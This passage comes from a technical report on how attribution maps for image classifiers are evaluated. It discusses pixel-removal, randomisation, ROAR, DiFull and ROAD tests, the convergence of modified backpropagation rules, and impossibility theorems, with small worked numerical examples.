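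Which of two methods scores better can depend on how many pixels are removed. Ancona and colleagues compared occlusion with integrated gradients on an image of a zero, using a digit classifier with sigmoid units. Removing pixels in the order given by occlusion changed the output more at first, but after about 20 pixels the order given by integrated gradients changed it more. A test that removed only the top 10 pixels would therefore rank the two methods differently from one that removed the top 100.

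### Randomising the network

A map that explains a trained network should depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested this by randomising the network's weights or the labels it was trained on. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Integrated gradients maps kept their outlines but not their signs, like the gradient-times-input maps in the earlier junco example. Randomising one layer at a time gave similar results.

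To explain the outlines, Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, whose output is the sum of its ReLUs over the whole image. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are active. In a plain area, all nine are in the same state, so the gradient is uniform, but an edge changes which ones are active. In a one-dimensional example with pixel values 0, 0, 1 and 1, each unit outputs ReLU(right pixel − left pixel). The pre-activations are 0, 1 and 0, so only the middle unit is active. The gradient is therefore (0, −1, 1, 0), which marks the edge even though the network is untrained.

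The plain gradient is the source of the zero-gradient problem, yet it passes the randomisation test, so passing does not show that a method avoids the problem. A method that turned the network's weights into meaningless random numbers would also pass, because its maps would change whenever the weights did. The test can identify methods that ignore the network, but it cannot establish that a method's maps are accurate.

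### Why most modified backward rules forget the last layers

Adebayo and colleagues left DeepLIFT out of their main comparison, although they grouped it with methods that approximate gradient-times-input. *When Explanations Lie* tested it along with seven other methods that modify the backward pass: guided backpropagation, the deconvolutional network, RectGrad, several versions of LRP, Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation and PatternAttribution. For all of them except DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule, the maps hardly depended on the later layers. The basic LRP rule is an exception because it equals gradient-times-input in a ReLU network.

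The cause is easiest to see in rules that pass back only positive relevance, such as the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0. For a given image, each layer then multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Suppose that every layer has two units and the same matrix:

A = [0.8, 0.3; 0.2, 0.7]

After one layer, relevance that started at the left-hand output arrives as (0.8, 0.2), and relevance that started at the right-hand output arrives as (0.3, 0.7). After eight layers, both arrive as about (0.60, 0.40), so the map is the same for both classes. *When Explanations Lie* proves that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1, so the starting signal affects only the strength of the result, not its direction.

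DeepLIFT's signals do not converge, because a negative weight can turn a positive contribution into a negative one during the backward pass, mixing the two kinds. When the researchers removed this mixing, DeepLIFT's signals converged as well.

They measured the effect on 200 images with a small six-layer network and two photograph classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They started the backward pass from two different random signals at a late layer and computed the cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) of the results at earlier layers. Nearly every method except DeepLIFT and basic LRP reached at least 0.99. One version of LRP with large negative terms converged less strongly on VGG-16, but its maps were noisy. LRP with only positive relevance already exceeded 0.999999 in the six-layer network.

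A second experiment compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class, using a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images. The converging methods scored close to 1, and the others between 0.4 and 0.8. The result for RectGrad contradicts Kim and colleagues, who had inspected its maps by eye and judged that they changed with the classifier's decision. *When Explanations Lie* also traces part of Adebayo's result for guided backpropagation to a programming error, which had kept the maps identical even after the early layers were randomized. After the correction, the maps were still insensitive to the later layers.

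DeepLIFT's success here is a good reason to prefer it to most modified backward rules, but not to the gradient, which does not converge either. These experiments concern what happens to a signal as it passes back through many layers, and a method can preserve the signal's direction while still stopping it at every inactive ReLU. *When Explanations Lie* suggests that people took so long to notice that some maps ignore the choice of class partly because the common test photographs usually contain a single object, so such a map still highlights something sensible.

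### Retraining after removing pixels

A classifier that has never seen half-erased photographs may lose accuracy because they look strange to it, even if the missing pixels did not matter. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
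2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels in each image with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered images.
4. Compare its test accuracy with that of a classifier trained after random removal.

If the map found the informative pixels, the new classifier should do much worse than one trained after pixels were removed at random. According to *When Explanations Lie*, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did equally badly in this test, and worse than the random baseline. ROAR therefore failed to distinguish integrated gradients, which depends on the later layers, from guided backpropagation, which largely ignores them.

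ROAR tests a different network from the one the maps explain, so the poor result for integrated gradients does not necessarily mean its maps are wrong. Suppose the training images for Network B always have i1 = i2, and the trained network uses both inputs, each contributing 0.5. If we remove i1 from every image and retrain, the new network can use i2 alone without losing accuracy. ROAR would count this against a map that ranked i1 first, although i1 did contribute to the original output. The test measures how much information about the class the remaining pixels contain, which depends on the data at least as much as on the network.

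The shape of the removed region may also reveal the class. If a method removes exactly the strokes of a handwritten 8, the hole is shaped like an 8, and a new classifier can learn to recognize it. Random removal leaves no such shape, which is one reason a method can score worse than chance.

ROAR is especially unsuitable for studying zero gradients because retraining can hide the effect of removing a redundant input. In Network B, the gradient vanishes because either input is enough, so a network retrained without one can rely on the other. The earlier test in which FullGrad did well on small photographs also retrained the classifier, so the same caution applies.

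### Regions that cannot matter

Instead of estimating which pixels matter, an experimenter can build a network in which some pixels certainly do not. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, call their version DiFull. They put four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid, run each one through the convolutional layers separately, and give each its own final classification layer. The logit for one photograph then cannot depend on the other three. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the right photograph:

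L = (positive attribution on that photograph) / (positive attribution on the whole grid)

A map that spreads attribution evenly scores 0.25, and a map with no attribution in the impossible regions scores 1. Rao and colleagues put a second photograph of the same class in the opposite corner, to catch methods that highlight anything resembling the class whether or not the network used it. They computed 2,000 maps per method for each setting, using VGG11 and ResNet18.

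For the methods in this report, the outcome follows from their formulas. If a pixel has no path to the logit, the logit's derivative with respect to that pixel is zero everywhere, so the plain gradient, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients all give it exactly zero. DeepLIFT would too, since its formula is also a sum over paths. DiFull can detect attributions that should not be there, but it can't detect missing ones, which are the error that zero gradients cause. For example, a map that highlighted one pixel in the correct photograph and nothing else would get a perfect score.

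Rao and colleagues also point out that the layer at which each method is applied affects many published rankings. Grad-CAM usually explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer, while gradient methods explain the network down to the pixels, which is harder. When the researchers applied the methods at the same layer, the apparent differences between some of them vanished.

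### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove limits on what a person can safely infer from an attribution. Their theorems cover methods that are complete and linear, and the main examples are integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of its attributions for each model. For a sufficiently rich class of models, such as neural networks, these methods cannot guarantee better answers than random guessing to some common questions, such as whether slightly increasing a feature would raise the output.

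Three small networks with one input show why completeness does not help with that question. Take x = 1 and a reference of 0:

| Network | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution to x | Slope at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Every complete method must give x an attribution of 1 in all three networks, because x is the only input and the output has risen by 1. But increasing x further would raise the top network's output, leave the middle network's unchanged and lower the bottom network's. Someone who sees only the attribution cannot tell which network it came from.

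The question is about sensitivity, and the plain gradient answers it correctly in all three rows. Complete methods were arguably never meant to answer it, and the attribution of 1 is correct as a contribution, because the input raised the output from 0 to 1. On this view, the theorems restate, with a proof, the distinction between the effect of changing an input further and the contribution it has already made. In practice, though, people read a bright pixel as one whose change would matter, and the theorems apply to that reading.

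Another reply is that the theorems prove only that misleading networks exist, and training may seldom produce them. That could well be true, but nobody can check it by looking at a map. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding on a concrete question, then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. In the table, one more run at x = 1.01 would be enough. Choosing the right runs is much harder for a photograph classifier such as VGG-16, which takes 224 × 224 colour pixels, or about 150,000 values, that interact in unknown ways.

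The theorems imply that repairing zero gradients makes a map better for answering one question but no better for answering another, so they don't favour either repairing the gradients or leaving them alone. Anyone testing a map's accuracy therefore needs to specify which question the map is meant to answer.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Klotz and colleagues compared DeepLIFT with occlusion, LRP, Grad-CAM and LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on partly covered images. They used three collections of aerial and satellite images and ten metrics of five kinds, and examined whether the metrics were reliable. Many of these images have no background because fields or forest fill the whole frame, so testing on them reveals assumptions that go unnoticed with ordinary photographs.

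| Kind of metric | What gets a good score | A weakness on aerial images |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The class score falls when high-ranked pixels go | The same feature elsewhere keeps the score high |
| Robustness | The map hardly changes under slight noise | Unrealistic noise confuses the classifier |
| Localisation | High values lie inside the labelled region | Any map is perfect if the class fills the image |
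| Complexity | A few pixels hold most of the attribution | An accurate map of a large forest looks bad |
| Randomisation | The map changes with the weights or the class | Classes that occur together share regions |

The faithfulness problem appeared when Klotz and colleagues tested an image that was mostly farmland. After they removed the 10% of pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest, the score for "agricultural land" was still 0.98. After they removed 90%, it was 0.31 if they started with the highest-ranked pixels and 0.72 if they started with the lowest-ranked. For an image covered by forest, the occlusion map marked the forest evenly, while the LRP map singled out a small area, which they consider misleading. Yet a complexity metric, on which higher is better, gave the occlusion map 0.08 and the LRP map 0.47.

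Completeness can also make a large region look unimportant merely because the total relevance is divided among many pixels. Klotz and colleagues show an image whose logits for farmland and urban land are about equal, so LRP distributes about the same total relevance for each class. The farmland covers a much larger area, and its pixels reached a relevance of only 0.02, compared with 0.18 for the urban land. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients also divide a fixed total, so their maps can have the same problem.

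The robustness and randomisation metrics were the most stable in this comparison, but neither kind can detect a zero-gradient error. In Network A at (−1, −1), for example, the plain gradient map is (0, 0) and stays at (0, 0) under slight noise, so it is perfectly robust. The faithfulness metrics come closer to testing whether DeepLIFT's repair works, but their results depend on the choice of replacement pixels.

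Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, compared integrated gradients on photographs with newer methods, including Archipelago, MoXI and H-Sets, that attribute the output to groups of interacting pixels or patches. They scored each map with ROAD, which replaces the highest-ranked pixels with noisy estimates from their neighbours and measures how much accuracy the classifier loses, without retraining the classifier. Higher scores are better. The table gives results for ImageNet, a large general collection, and CUB, a collection of bird photographs, averaged over 1,000 correctly classified images.

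| Images and classifier | Integrated gradients | Archipelago | MoXI | H-Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet, ResNet101 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet121 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV3 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| CUB, VGG16 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| CUB, ResNet101 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| CUB, DenseNet121 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
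| CUB, MobileNetV3 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

H-Sets, the researchers' own method, had the highest score in every row. Integrated gradients was far behind on ImageNet with MobileNetV3 but within 0.05 of H-Sets on all four bird classifiers, so its results on one classifier or set of images would not carry over to the next.

The metrics also rank the methods differently. Mehrotra and colleagues measured how concentrated each map was, on a scale where 1 is the most concentrated. On the bird images with VGG16, Archipelago scored 0.92 and integrated gradients scored 0.67. On ROAD, Archipelago scored 0.06, meaning that the pixels it highlighted hardly affected the classifier, while integrated gradients scored 0.61.

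ROAD may put integrated gradients at a disadvantage because integrated gradients produces scattered maps. A single missing pixel is easy to estimate from its neighbours, so replacing it removes little information, while replacing a solid patch removes much more. Another result suggests that integrated gradients finds useful pixels. H-Sets uses it to choose the pixels from which each group grows. When Mehrotra and colleagues chose these starting pixels at random instead, the ROAD score fell from 0.26 to 0.17 on ImageNet with ResNet101 and from 0.65 to 0.50 on the bird images with VGG16.

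This comparison cannot show how much repairing the zero gradient helps, because every method in it either makes that repair or avoids gradients. The MambaLIFT comparison between DeepLIFT's own rules and integrated gradients has the same limitation, since both repair the zero gradient.

### Isolating the zero gradient

A more direct experiment would first measure how much of the output the switched-off units account for. In the last hidden layer, this takes only two forward passes, because each unit changes the logit by its change in activation times its weight, and these changes add up exactly. At least for that layer, this measurement would test the claim that saturation is uncommon in the digit classifier without relying on a ranking of methods.

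For the earlier layers, one could run a hybrid backward pass that uses DeepLIFT's Rescale multiplier only at units that are active on the reference and inactive on the image, and the ordinary derivative everywhere else. The hybrid would differ from gradient-times-difference only in replacing the zero gradients at those units, so comparing the two on the digit-erasing test could isolate the effect of those zeros. Both methods would still give x the same exaggerated attribution of 11 for ReLU(x − 10) at x = 11, where the unit has switched on instead of off.
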